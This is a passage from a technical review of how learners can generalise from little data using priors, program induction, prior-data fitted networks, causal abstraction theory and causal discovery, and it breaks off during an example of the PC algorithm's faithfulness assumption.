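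The bound assumes that H contains a correct rule and that new cases come from the same source as the examples, so it does not guarantee robustness to changed conditions. If the short rule "green means cow" fits a few hundred photographs, the bound correctly implies that the rule will keep working on similar photographs, but it does not apply to photographs taken on a beach.

### Priors learned from other tasks

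A learner can get a suitable prior from earlier tasks. Bayesian program learning, a system that Lake and two colleagues published in 2015, represents a handwritten character as a small program for drawing it. The program picks pen movements from a library, joins them into strokes and places each stroke relative to the others. The system uses drawings of other alphabets to build this library and to estimate how much people's strokes vary. Given one picture of an unfamiliar character, it searches for programs that could have drawn it. It then recognises further pictures by computing how likely those programs are to have produced them. In tests with a single example of each character, it made about as few mistakes as people did.

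The program describes how a pen produced the ink, so it is a modest causal model as well as an abstract one. But the designers supplied the idea that characters consist of strokes, and the system had already learned from many other characters before it was given the new one.

In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) tested whether a learner could acquire the general idea of cause and effect in the same way. Their simulated learner observed 50 systems, each with four yes/no variables. One variable in each system was an intervention, set from outside, but the learner did not know what interventions were. It had a list of eleven possible laws, such as "variables of type A have no causes within the system", "variables of type A directly affect at most one other variable" and "nothing causes anything". A theory was any consistent combination of up to five laws,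 which gave 691 theories, all equally probable at the start.

In most runs, the learner identified the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, often before it had worked out what caused what in the individual systems. After about 60 observations per system, it found the causal links as well as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction".

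The effect arises because every system provides evidence about the shared theory. Suppose the observations from one system favour the correct theory by only 1.2 to 1. Fifty such systems together favour it by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,000 to 1, even if the links within each system are still unclear. The number of systems therefore mattered more in the simulations than the number of observations per system. Learning was very slow with five systems, regardless of how many observations each had, and fast with 500 systems and three observations of each.

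Small data here means few observations per system, but 30 observations of each of 50 systems add up to 1,500. The learner also learned extremely slowly without a clue about which variables were interventions. Imperfect clues were enough. Two features that each marked a quarter of the interventions worked nearly as well as one that marked them all. Goodman and colleagues suggest that infants may have clues like these, such as the feeling of having done something themselves.

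The simulation shows what an ideal learner could do with data that follow the correct theory. The learner compared every theory with every possible set of causal links among four variables. There are only 543 such sets, but ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸.

### Rules from Bach chorales

Yu, Evans and Varshney (2023), in *Information Lattice Learning*, use a prior that consists of a few basic operations. In their method, a rule sorts possible observations into groups and gives the frequency of each group. Ten items can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so a learner can't try every grouping of a much larger set. Their system considers only groupings it can build from operations such as putting notes in order, subtracting one from another or taking the remainder after division, and from symmetries such as shifting everything up by the same amount. Before using any data, it arranges these groupings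 from coarse to fine in a structure called a lattice. It then searches the lattice for a few simple rules that together account for much of the data.

In one example, two people play 12-key pianos at the same time, one note each. Tom plays only black keys, and Jerry always plays a higher key than Tom. On a chart of the note pairs, people quickly see that the points form five columns and all lie above the diagonal. Standard clustering methods grouped the points by distance, and none of their clusters overlapped with either pattern by even half. Information lattice learning recovered both patterns exactly.

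The system learned from the soprano and bass lines of Bach's chorales that the soprano stays above the bass, that both mostly keep to the notes of one scale, and that the intervals between them are usually consonant. It also learned that notes 12 keys apart play the same role, which is the idea of an octave. The designers had not told it about octaves, but they had given it the operation of taking remainders.

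For a larger test, Yu and colleagues ran the method on 370 four-part chorales and compared the resulting rules with an undergraduate music theory syllabus of 75 topics. They set aside seven topics that require more than the pitch and duration of notes, which was all the input contained. The rules covered 45 of the other 68, or 66%. Most of the missed topics concerned structure over longer stretches, such as phrases, changes of key and sonata form. Yu and colleagues matched the rules to the topics themselves and report no other learner's score on the same list, so it is hard to say how good 66% is.

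Abstraction helps with small data here by grouping rare events into more common types. A particular chord may follow another only once in all 370 chorales. If the system groups chords by their role in the key, the same progression may occur hundreds of times, and the system can learn that a dominant seventh chord usually leads to the tonic.

The rules can be simple, readable and correct about the data without being causal. Yu and colleagues also gave their system a list of two-element compounds drawn from the first twenty elements. One rule it learned was that the second element in a formula is never argon, potassium or calcium. For argon, the rule reflects chemistry, because argon hardly forms compounds at all. Potassium and calcium form many compounds, but they never come second because chemists write metals first by convention.

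A variant of the method recognises handwritten digits. It measures how smoothly one picture can deform into another and gives each new digit the label of the stored picture that needs the least deformation. It reached nearly 75% accuracy with one example of each digit and 90% with ten. It beat TextCaps, a neural network designed for small datasets, at every size up to 20 examples per digit, but TextCaps was catching up quickly. Yu and colleagues also report that, with 51 pictures selected as good prototypes, their method scored 90% and TextCaps 32%. Such pictures suit a method that compares new digits with stored ones, so the earlier comparison, which used the first pictures in the dataset, is fairer. This variant stores pictures and a measure of distance, so readable rules don't explain its success with few examples.

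### World models written as programs

Program induction can also produce a world model, which predicts how a situation develops, including after an action. In a video game, the model might be code containing a rule that pressing "left" moves the player two pixels to the left, or that touching a skull takes away a life. A few seconds of play may be enough to suggest such a rule, which then applies everywhere in the game. A neural network would have to learn the same thing by adjusting many weights.

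*PoE-World* (2025) describes an earlier system, WorldCoder, as learning from little data but struggling beyond simple grid worlds. WorldCoder searches for one large program that covers the whole environment, and the search becomes too hard as the program grows. If a language has ten building blocks, there are 10²⁰ possible programs of 20 blocks. A system that can search separately for four programs of five blocks each has only 100,000 candidates for each one, or 400,000 in total.

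*PoE-World* uses many small programs. Each one gives probabilities for what happens next, and the system multiplies these probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a player presses "left" beside a wall. The program for the left button gives a 90% probability to moving and 10% to staying put. The program for walls gives 1% to moving and 99% to staying put. The products are 0.009 for moving and 0.099 for staying put, so the combined model gives a 92% probability to staying put, without either program having to refer to the other.

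The paper reports that, after a brief demonstration, the system built world models accurate enough for planning in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where the player must explore many rooms. The system also used these models as simulators for training a game-playing agent. This is a large step from grid worlds, though the system still relies on a separate planner to choose actions.

Better search can't recover information that a brief demonstration leaves out. If the demonstrator jumps over every skull, the recording never shows what a skull does. The learner then has to rely on its prior, which may well be good. Language models, which now commonly write the candidate programs, are trained on text about many games in which skulls are dangerous.

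Researchers also use program induction on the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to infer how one coloured grid turns into another.

### Relearning only what has changed

In the heart-failure model, a learner needs less data if it relearns only the mechanism that has changed. Seven numbers describe the patients completely: the share who are old, the rate of exercise in each age group, and the four risks. Only the two exercise rates differ at the second hospital, which prescribes exercise to its older patients. A hundred patients, half of them old, would be enough to estimate each rate to within about six percentage points.

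A description that ignores the direction of causation can be just as accurate at the first hospital. It could start with the share of patients who have heart failure, then give the rate of exercise among those with and without it, and then the share of old patients in each of the four resulting groups. This description also has seven numbers, but all seven are different at the second hospital. Old patients make up half of those who exercise and have heart failure at the first hospital, and 94% at the second. A learner with this description would have to relearn all seven numbers, although the hospitals differ in only one respect.

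*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the idea to mechanisms that reappear in a different place. In its simplest example, a learner sees three digits and has to predict a fourth. In the old data, the fourth is usually the first digit minus the second, but in the new data it is usually the third minus the second. None of the three digits, alone or in combination, has the same relation to the answer in both sets of data, so a method that looks for invariant features would find none. The subtraction itself is the same in both, so a learner that has stored it separately only has to find out which digits to subtract.

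They call a chain of such steps a circuit. A circuit can compute something that no single step in the old data does. For example, a learner that has seen maximums, minimums and remainders can combine them to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both.

Their first guarantee is for a learner that knows the structure of the circuit and which steps match a mechanism in the old data. Apart from constant factors, its error beyond the unavoidable is at most

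m · k/N + u · k/n,

where N and n are the numbers of old and new examples, m is the number of steps with a match in the old data, u is the number without one, and k is the size of the largest table that a step requires. For steps that combine two digits, k is 1,000. If every step has a match, the learner can do well without any new examples. A single unmatched step can require new examples in the thousands.

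When the structure is unknown, as it usually is, the learner can try every possible arrangement of steps, build a predictor for each and choose the one that does best on examples it has held back. This resembles the shortlist in the skin-cancer example, except that the learner makes the list itself. The extra error is proportional to √(T³ log T / n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of held-back examples. A circuit with twice as many steps therefore needs more than eight times as many held-back examples to keep the extra error the same.

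How fast the learner adapts therefore depends on what it learned before. For numbers up to 1,000, the circuit for the greatest common divisor takes about 3,000 steps if the old data include subtraction but not remainders, and about 30 if they include remainders. By the formula, that reduces the number of new examples needed by a factor of more than a million. The choice of programming language has the same effect on program induction.

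The guarantees have strict conditions:

- The variables take a limited number of separate values, and every combination of values has some minimum probability.
- The variables have no hidden common causes, and the learner knows the order in which they arise.
- A step counts as matched only if its mechanism is exactly the same as one in the old data.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested the method on artificial sequences of digits, with 50,000 old examples. When the new examples included the intermediate steps, the method needed only five of them to do about as well as a learner given the structure. When the new examples included only the inputs and the answer, it needed about 15. When the last step was a multiplication that the old data did not contain, the method did about as well as learning from the new examples alone, while methods that pooled old and new data did much worse.

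In the test with greatest common divisors, the method matched the fully informed learner after about 20 examples. After 1,000 examples, it gave the right answer about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a learner that used only the new data. That comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because there are only 100 pairs of digits. After 1,000 examples, each pair has come up about ten times, so a simple table of the most common answer to each pair should beat 74%.

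The exhaustive search also becomes impossible for long sequences. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim built a neural network that approximates it, but the network lost much of the advantage, and they have not proved that it finds what the full search would.

Zayaan S (2025), in *Causal-Symbolic Meta-Learning (CSML)*, reports far larger gains from a network that learns one causal graph from many tasks and then adjusts only its final part for each new task. On questions about interventions in a simulated world of balls and ramps, it scored 92%, compared with 40% for the best alternative. This is weak evidence because the author designed both the method and the benchmark, gives few details of the experiments, and includes no benchmark results from other teams.

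### Networks trained on simulated causes

The methods so far produce an explicit rule, program or graph. A prior-data fitted network learns from a few examples without producing any of these. Its developers write a simulator that generates random causal models, and they train the network in three steps, which they repeat many thousands or millions of times:

1. The simulator draws a causal model at random and generates a small dataset D from it.
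2. The training program hides some of the answers.
3. The program adjusts the network's weights so that, given the visible data, the network assigns a higher probability to the hidden answers.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a new dataset as input, much as one puts examples into a chatbot's instructions, and the network fills in the missing answers in one pass. If ψ stands for a causal model from the simulator, the best possible answer is

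P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, ψ) · P(ψ | D),

which is the average of every model's prediction, weighted by how probable the model is given the data. This is the same reasoning as in the number example, with the simulator as the prior. The network learns to approximate the sum without ever listing the models.

The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which predicts missing entries in tables. It trained only on synthetic data but has reached state-of-the-art results on real tables. Do-PFN and CausalPFN use the same approach to estimate the effects of interventions. A simulator can produce both a set of records and the result of an intervention on the same system, so a network can learn to estimate the result from the records. If a hospital's records leave out age, though, causal models with and without a hidden common cause may fit them equally well. The network's estimate will then depend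 on how often its simulator produced each kind of model.

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) test this approach in detail in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*. Their network, TipPFN, estimates how close a system is to a tipping point, such as the collapse of an animal population. They trained it on about a million tasks from roughly 120,000 simulated systems. In each system, up to 16 variables influenced one another in random ways, and a slowly changing condition pushed the system towards one of three kinds of tipping point.

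At test time, TipPFN received part of a new time series and up to two complete series from the same system as examples. Each score below is the probability that the model ranked a series heading for a tipping point as riskier than one that was not, so 0.5 is chance. The last column gives TabPFN's scores with the same two examples.

| Data | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, one example | TipPFN, two examples | TabPFN, two examples |
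|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 datasets | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Extinction of water fleas | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Noisy laboratory system | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Ocean current under rapid change (simulated) | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Overheating compost (simulated) | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

On average, two examples help a great deal. The ocean-current result is the most impressive, because that system tips when conditions change too fast, a kind of tipping point the training did not include. With no examples, TipPFN's ranking was worse than chance, so its prior was misleading, but a single example corrected it. But examples do not always help. One example made the seizure predictions much worse than none, and the compost predictions also got worse. No method did much better than chance on the laboratory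 system. The figures may be slightly optimistic, because Sevinchan and colleagues chose each method's settings to give the best average on these same datasets.

TabPFN's lower score suggests that causal training data alone are not enough. TipPFN has a similar design, but its simulator was made for tipping points. Other changes to the training may account for some of the difference, but the most likely explanation is that TipPFN's prior suited the task.

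These networks can learn from a few examples without being readable. An engineer can read the simulator's code to see what the network's prior was meant to be, but a cardiologist or an ecologist gets only a prediction with a range of uncertainty. The network does not show which causal models it gave the most weight, and nobody can correct a wrong assumption about one mechanism as they could in the heart-failure model.

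kausable, the Heidelberg company that developed TipPFN with researchers from Columbia and Edinburgh, makes broader claims for the approach. Its founders told Tech.eu in July 2026, when the company announced €12 million in funding, that their models learn "directly from causal relationships" and take on new tasks from a handful of examples without retraining. They said that they had tested TipPFN in 15 domains and that it could predict epileptic seizures and power blackouts before they happened.

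The published results support the claim about learning from a handful of examples, on average and for tipping points. They give less support to the claim about real-world prediction, because 12 of the 15 datasets behind the average are simulations, and three of those come from the same families of systems as the training data. The blackout result comes from a single recording, in which TipPFN's estimate indicated instability two minutes before the failure became apparent. On causal reasoning, the tests measured how well the network ranked risks but did not require it to identify a cause or predict the effect of an intervention.

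## When is a simple causal model a truthful summary of a complicated system?

Blood carries two kinds of cholesterol. LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

heart risk = 2 × LDL − HDL,

and that a researcher simplifies the model by adding the two together and keeping only total cholesterol. The simpler model has no answer to the question of what happens if a diet sets the total to 200. An LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50 give a risk of 250, while 100 of each gives a risk of 100.

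*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes experiments that assigned people to diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. Some found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced heart disease. The results probably differed because the diets changed different kinds of cholesterol. More patients would not have settled the dispute, because the effect of total cholesterol depends on which kind changes.

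Adding variables together works well in other cases. Suppose a room has two electric heaters, and each kilowatt from either one raises the temperature by 2 degrees. You can then predict the temperature rise from the total wattage without knowing how much each heater supplies.

The heaters don't have to be interchangeable. If each has a thermometer beside it, and a kilowatt raises the nearer thermometer by 3 degrees and the farther one by 1, the average reading still rises by 2 degrees per kilowatt, whichever heater is on. Rubenstein and colleagues prove more generally that in linear systems, the average of the causes determines the average of the effects, apart from noise, if each cause's effects add up to the same total.

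### Two routes to the same answer

The formal condition compares two ways of predicting the result of an action. Call the detailed model L and the simple model H. A function τ translates states of L into states of H, so it turns an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50 into a total of 200. A second function, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Rubenstein and colleagues call H an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

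τ(P_L under i) = P_H under ω(i),

where P stands for the probabilities of the possible outcomes. On the left, someone intervenes on the detailed model and then translates the outcome. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the simple model.

For example, if the heaters are set to 0.5 and 1.5 kilowatts, the thermometers in the detailed model rise by 3 and 5 degrees, an average of 4. In the simple model, the total of 2 kilowatts also gives a rise of 4 degrees. In the cholesterol example, the detailed model gives 250 for one diet and 100 for another, but the simple model has to give the same answer for both.

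Rubenstein and colleagues place two requirements on ω. It must be surjective, so every intervention in H is the translation of at least one intervention in L. Otherwise, the simple model could include actions that nobody can carry out. It must also preserve order, so if one intervention only adds to another, its translation must only add to the other's translation. For example, someone can remove one light bulb from a room and then a second, so a simple model in which the second step required putting the first bulb back would be a poor guide for planning.

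The condition covers only the interventions on an agreed list. The result about averages covers setting both heaters at once, but not setting one while a thermostat controls the other, because the total then still varies. A short list can also let an otherwise bad summary pass the test. If everyone's HDL is 50 and the available treatments change only LDL, the risk is always 2 × total − 150, so total cholesterol passes.

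### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. For example, if a model of the tides and a model of a toaster each have their noise fixed at a single value and allow no interventions, each has only one possible state. A translation that maps every setting of one model's variables to the actual state of the other satisfies the equation, so each model counts as an exact transformation of the other.

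Their first repair is to make the two routes agree in every individual case and not just in their overall probabilities. For every setting u of the noise in L, there must be a corresponding setting τ_U(u) in H such that

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

Beckers and Halpern call this a uniform transformation. Total cholesterol no longer passes, because it worked only while everyone's HDL happened to be 50.

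A convenient choice of ω can still hide differences between models. Suppose one switch controls another in the first model, but the two are unconnected in the second. If the only interventions allowed are setting the controlling switch in the first model and setting both switches to the same position in the second, the models behave identically. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. An intervention on L translates into the intervention on H that leaves exactly the same simple states possible. If H has no such intervention, the intervention on L has no translation.

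The definition also requires τ to be surjective, meaning that every state of H corresponds to at least one state of L. Otherwise, the simple model could contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks. A model that meets all these conditions is a τ-abstraction.

A strong abstraction has the longest possible list of interventions. Every intervention on H must be the translation of one on L, and the two routes must agree for every intervention on L that has a translation. Some useful summaries are not strong abstractions. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its mass m, speed v and height h, then summarise these as kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. Doubling the mass doubles both energies, but the simple model predicts no change. This is because any pair of energies is possible at any mass, so the rule translates "double the mass" as "do nothing". The summary works if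 people always set mass, speed and height together.

Another of their examples is a grid of 10,000 black or white pixels, summarised by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Making the whole upper half black also makes at least 2,500 pixels in the left half black. This summary is therefore not a strong abstraction, which would require that each number can be set independently. Counting the black pixels in the two overlapping halves as a single total avoids the problem.

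A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction with one further property, which is that each simple variable has its own group of detailed variables. The variables of L fall into separate groups Z₁, …, Zₙ, possibly with some left over that H ignores, and

Yᵢ = τᵢ(Zᵢ)

for each variable Yᵢ of H. In the heated room, the two wattages form one group and the two thermometer readings form another. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most useful definition in practice. It also suits a human reader, who can point to the part of the system that each concept describes.

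One conjecture is that strong abstractions are always constructive under minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the grouping that constructive abstractions require is an extra requirement, at least without those conditions.

The most familiar constructive abstraction merges several versions of a treatment. For example, a doctor might record both 10 and 12 milligrams of a drug as "low dose". *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) requires that each individual have the same outcome under either version. Equal averages are not enough. If half the patients do better on 10 milligrams and half on 12, the averages may match even though the dose affects every patient's outcome.

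The definitions apply to any detailed causal model, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses them with a neural network in that role.

### How wrong is an imperfect summary?

Few real summaries exactly match the system they describe. Suppose one heater raises the average reading by 2.0 degrees per kilowatt and the other by 2.2, while the simple model assumes 2.1 for both. If each heater can supply up to 2 kilowatts, the simple model is wrong by at most 0.2 degrees, when one heater is at full power and the other is off. If all combinations of settings are equally likely, the average error is about 0.07 degrees.

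Beckers and Halpern, with Frederick Eberhardt, extended their definitions to such cases in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). They give each abstraction a number, α, that measures how far apart the results of the two routes can be. This number depends on how a researcher measures distance between states of the simple model, so an α of 0.2 can be interpreted only if we know the units and how much weight each variable was given.

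They also show that, under certain conditions, a researcher can treat an approximate abstraction as an exact abstraction of a slightly different system. For instance, the total wattage exactly summarizes a room where both heaters supply 2.1 degrees per kilowatt. All the error then comes from misdescribing the heaters rather than from adding their wattages together.

Later methods measure the error as either the worst case or the average over interventions. The choice matters when, for example, a summary of a drug's effects is accurate at ordinary doses but badly wrong for an overdose. If overdoses are rare, the average error will be small, but a hospital should care about the worst case.

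Total cholesterol is a poor summary even if we allow approximation. The true risks of the two diets are 150 apart, so any single risk the simple model gives for a total of 200 will be wrong by at least 75 for one of them.

### Using a summary that mixes different causes

People may still want to use such a summary because they have no finer measurements. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) study this case in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. They start from what they call the abstract invariance condition, which allows two detailed values to share one simple value only if they have the same effects on everything downstream. Researchers usually assume this condition, but they can rarely check it because they don't know the true mechanisms. Methods that compress data without regard to causes are likely to violate it.

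Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3 and 10% of the time under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. A data scientist who records only "cheap" or "expensive" cannot say how often claims would succeed if someone were put on a cheap plan, because the rate is 90% for one cheap plan and 10% for the other.

Xia and Bareinboim propose treating "cheap" as a random draw from the cheap plans, with probabilities that reflect the lost detail. They call the result a projected abstraction. In their example, 40% of the first company's plans are plan 1 and 10% are plan 2, so a cheap plan from that company leads to a successful claim 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The second company has the opposite proportions, so its rate is 26%. If each company supplies half the plans, the overall rate is 50%.

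These numbers are well defined but less stable than the effects of the plans themselves. If the first company starts selling more of plan 2, its 74% will fall even though neither plan has changed. In the detailed model, the company affects claims only through the plan. The simple model also needs an arrow from the company to the claim, because the company partly indicates which cheap plan a customer has.

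A mechanism between coarse variables can change whenever the mix of details beneath them changes, which weakens the argument that causal models survive a change of conditions. This may partly explain why hand-picked causes did so poorly in Nastl and Hardt's tables. For example, a column for former smoking groups people who smoked for a year with people who smoked for forty. The relation between that column and diabetes could differ between populations even if tobacco affects everyone in the same way.

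### Learning the summary from data

So far, someone has supplied both models and the translation between them. Several groups are trying to learn some of these from data, and their methods differ mainly in what the user must provide.

Xia and Bareinboim's method starts with a given grouping and causal graph. It determines which questions about the simple variables the available data can answer, then estimates the answers. In their earlier work, a simple model could already count as an abstraction for a single causal effect without matching the detailed model in every respect. They tested projected abstractions on images and reported good results even after extreme compression. In their theory, "limited data" means data of a limited kind, such as records without experiments, and their theorems do not show that a few examples are enough.

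Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, learn the translation τ between two given models. Their concern is that a translation learned in one environment may fail in another. An exact transformation has to hold in only one environment, as total cholesterol did when everyone's HDL was 50. A uniform transformation has to hold in all possible environments, and no dataset covers all of them. They aim for something in between:

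find the τ that minimizes the largest average error over all environments within a distance ε of the observed one.

The average is over interventions, and the distance between environments measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. With ε at zero, the learner treats the observed environment as exact. A larger ε protects against bigger changes but makes the learner more conservative. Small samples call for a larger ε because the observed environment may differ from the true one by chance, and Felekis and colleagues derive bounds that help in choosing ε.

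They report that the method beats earlier ones when the environment shifts and when the user has made mistakes in the causal models or in the translation of interventions. But the theory assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and the learned translation is linear. The guarantee covers only environments within the chosen distance, so the method can't account for a completely new kind of change.

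#### Finding the simple variables

A user who doesn't understand a system can't propose a simple model of it. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the simple model's variables as well, using only data about the detailed ones. They assume that the detailed variables influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. If eight variables all influence eight others, a graph of the direct links has 64 arrows, but a graph with a single factor in between needs only 16.

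They prove that a causal model of the factors is a uniform transformation of the detailed model. To ensure that the learner finds the right factors, they add an "anchor" assumption: each factor must have at least one variable that influences only that factor, and at least one variable that only that factor influences. The user does not have to know which variables these are. Other variables can belong to several factors, so the assumption is weaker than the strict grouping of a constructive abstraction. Even so, the data determine the factors only up to relabelling and a change of scale, and determining them up to scale requires some of the mechanisms to be linear.

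Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems of 16 to 128 variables with three to eight factors. They generated five systems for each set-up and trained 60 versions of the model on each. In the 13 set-ups where theory predicts recovery up to a change of scale, the average correlation between the learned factors and the true ones was 0.83. This is less impressive than it looks, because in six set-ups deliberately scrambled factors still scored between 0.58 and 0.70, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 for the method itself.

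They also tried it on five small neural networks that had learned to tell whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. The method used the activity of 96 artificial neurons to find a factor that had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. It found weaker signs of divisibility by 3, and the networks may use some other shortcut. Neither test used data from a natural system or measured how few examples the method needs. The user must also supply the right number of factors, which is a large part of the answer.

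#### Does the meaning survive retraining?

Two networks trained on the same data can store the same information differently. One might record an object's position as distances north and east, while the other might use distances along two diagonals. Both pairs of numbers give the same position, but the first number means something different in each network. Theorists call such a pair a block, and some learning methods have been proved to recover each block as a whole, though not the particular coordinates used inside it.

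Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that a constructive abstraction built on such blocks survives this ambiguity. Any reversible change within blocks preserves every such abstraction. So does moving the numbers to new positions, as long as the user keeps track of which numbers belong to which concept. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction.

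A change of variables that mixes blocks can make an intervention on one variable depend on the value of another. Suppose we have two yes/no variables, x₁ and x₂, and replace x₁ with y₁, which records whether x₁ and x₂ differ. To set x₁ to "no", we now have to copy the current value of x₂ into y₁ instead of setting y₁ to a fixed value. We also can't read x₁ from y₁ alone.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the result with artificial data generated from four hidden numbers. They trained one reference network and ten others, then discarded six of the ten because they could not reproduce their inputs accurately. They used labelled examples to identify which block held which concept. When they transferred interventions designed for the reference network to the remaining four, they got nearly the intended result, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012. The networks' error in reproducing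 unaltered inputs was about 0.008. Each figure comes from 5,000 examples. The experiment shows that an abstraction, once found, can transfer between networks under conditions chosen to match the theory.

| Method | What the user must provide | What the method adds |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Bareinboim | The grouping, a causal graph and data on the detailed variables | Causal effects between the simple variables |
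| Felekis and colleagues | Both causal models, matching interventions and data from one environment for each model | A translation that tolerates some change of environment |
| Saulus and colleagues | Data on the detailed variables, with and without interventions, and the number of factors | The simple variables, their links and the translation |
| Zaghw and colleagues | The blocks and an exact abstraction built on them | A guarantee that the abstraction survives certain changes of representation |

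### Matching the mechanisms as well

All these definitions compare the two models' predictions after an intervention. They don't require each mechanism in the simple model to correspond to an identifiable part of the detailed one. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stronger version, in which each simple mechanism must match a particular arrangement of detailed mechanisms once the inputs and outputs are translated. This would matter to a cardiologist who wants to check or correct one part of a model at a time. The paper works out which groupings of variables allow this, but leaves open how often real abstractions meet the condition.

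Lorenz and Tull mainly aim to bring the competing definitions of causal abstraction into one mathematical framework. They distinguish abstractions that start from a concrete action from those that start from an abstract question. The concrete action "set the heaters to 0.5 and 1.5 kilowatts" translates into the abstract action "set the total to 2 kilowatts". Translating back is harder because many pairs of settings add up to 2. But the general question "what happens when someone sets the total?" translates naturally into "what happens when someone sets both heaters?". Lorenz and Tull argue that most definitions are easier to understand when they start from the abstract question. The work is theoretical, and they note that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation.

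### The right level depends on the question

Even a perfect test of consistency would not be enough to choose a level of description. Every model is an exact transformation of itself, so the most detailed model always passes. A model whose only variable never changes can also pass, since it makes no predictions that could be wrong. Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations. Beckers and Halpern say the choice of which differences to treat as inessential is partly "in the eye of the beholder" and may depend on the application.

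In the room with two thermometers, a building manager who cares about the average temperature needs only the total wattage. Someone whose desk is beside the first heater needs both wattages separately, because a kilowatt from that heater warms the desk three times as much as one from the far heater. Even if the two people had identical records of the room, more data would not identify one summary that is right for both, because the right summary depends on which temperature each person cares about.

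A learner therefore needs information that is not in the data: which outcomes matter, which interventions people might carry out, and how large an error they will accept. Some methods require the user to supply part of this. Saulus and colleagues describe an earlier approach, targeted reduction, in which the user names one variable of interest and the learner builds a simple model of what affects it. The model summarizes the system for that purpose, and a user with a different question may need another one.

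## Can a learner find causes and causal variables in limited data?

Comparing a simple causal model with a detailed one requires the detailed one, which is often unavailable and has to be inferred from data. Causal discovery starts with measured variables and tries to work out which cause which. Causal representation learning also has to find the variables themselves.

### Different graphs that fit the same data

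Suppose a survey records how badly people sleep (X), how stressed they are (Y) and how often they have headaches (Z), and all three turn out to be correlated. Several explanations are plausible:

- X → Y → Z: bad sleep causes stress, and stress causes headaches.
- X ← Y ← Z: headaches cause stress, and stress causes bad sleep.
- X ← Y → Z: stress causes both.

Under all of these explanations, bad sleep and headaches are correlated overall but independent among people with the same level of stress. If bad sleep causes headaches only by causing stress, a doctor who knows how stressed a patient is learns nothing more about the headaches by asking about sleep. The same holds if the chain runs the other way or if stress causes both problems. In a linear model with bell-curve noise, if stress has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other two variables, sleep and headaches have a correlation of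 0.25 under every explanation, so collecting more survey replies would not show which explanation is right.

Observation alone can, however, reveal the graph X → Y ← Z. If bad sleep and headaches each cause stress and have no other connection, they are uncorrelated overall but correlated among equally stressed people, because a stressed person who sleeps well is more likely to have headaches than one who sleeps badly.

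Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) explains that two graphs are in the same class if they directly link the same pairs of variables and have the same cases of two unlinked causes sharing an effect. Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 classes, and only four graphs are alone in their class. For the other 21, even unlimited observations would leave the direction of at least one arrow undecided. The number of graphs rises to 29,281 for five variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

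The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, looks for the right class without listing every graph:

1. It starts with a link between every pair of variables.
2. It removes the link between two variables if they are independent, either overall or among cases that share the same values of some other variables.
3. It looks for triples A–B–C in which A and C have no link. If step 2 separated A and C without holding B fixed, both arrows must point at B.
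4. It adds any other arrows that follow from these and leaves the remaining links without a direction.

### How many cases it takes

Step 2 depends on statistical tests, which miss weak correlations in small samples. At the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 85 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 783 cases for a correlation of 0.1. The number needed is roughly 7.85/r², where r is the correlation, so a correlation half as strong needs about four times as many cases.

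Correlations also shrink along a chain. If each step of X → Y → Z has a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between X and Z is only 0.09, and detecting it takes about 970 cases.

Learning a graph requires many tests, and each can go wrong. If a graph has five links and the learner has an independent 80% chance of detecting each, it has a 33% chance of finding all five. When the algorithm fails to detect a correlation, it takes this as evidence that the variables are independent. One missed correlation can therefore remove a real link and then, through step 3, reverse the direction of another.

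### Effects that nearly cancel

The PC algorithm assumes that the data contain no independences except those that the graph implies. This assumption is called faithfulness, and it fails when a cause acts along two paths whose effects cancel. An example with invented numbers uses the three-variable model from Uhler and colleagues. Let X₁ be exercise, X₂ appetite and X₃ weight, with independent noise terms of variance 1:

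X₁ = ε₁,
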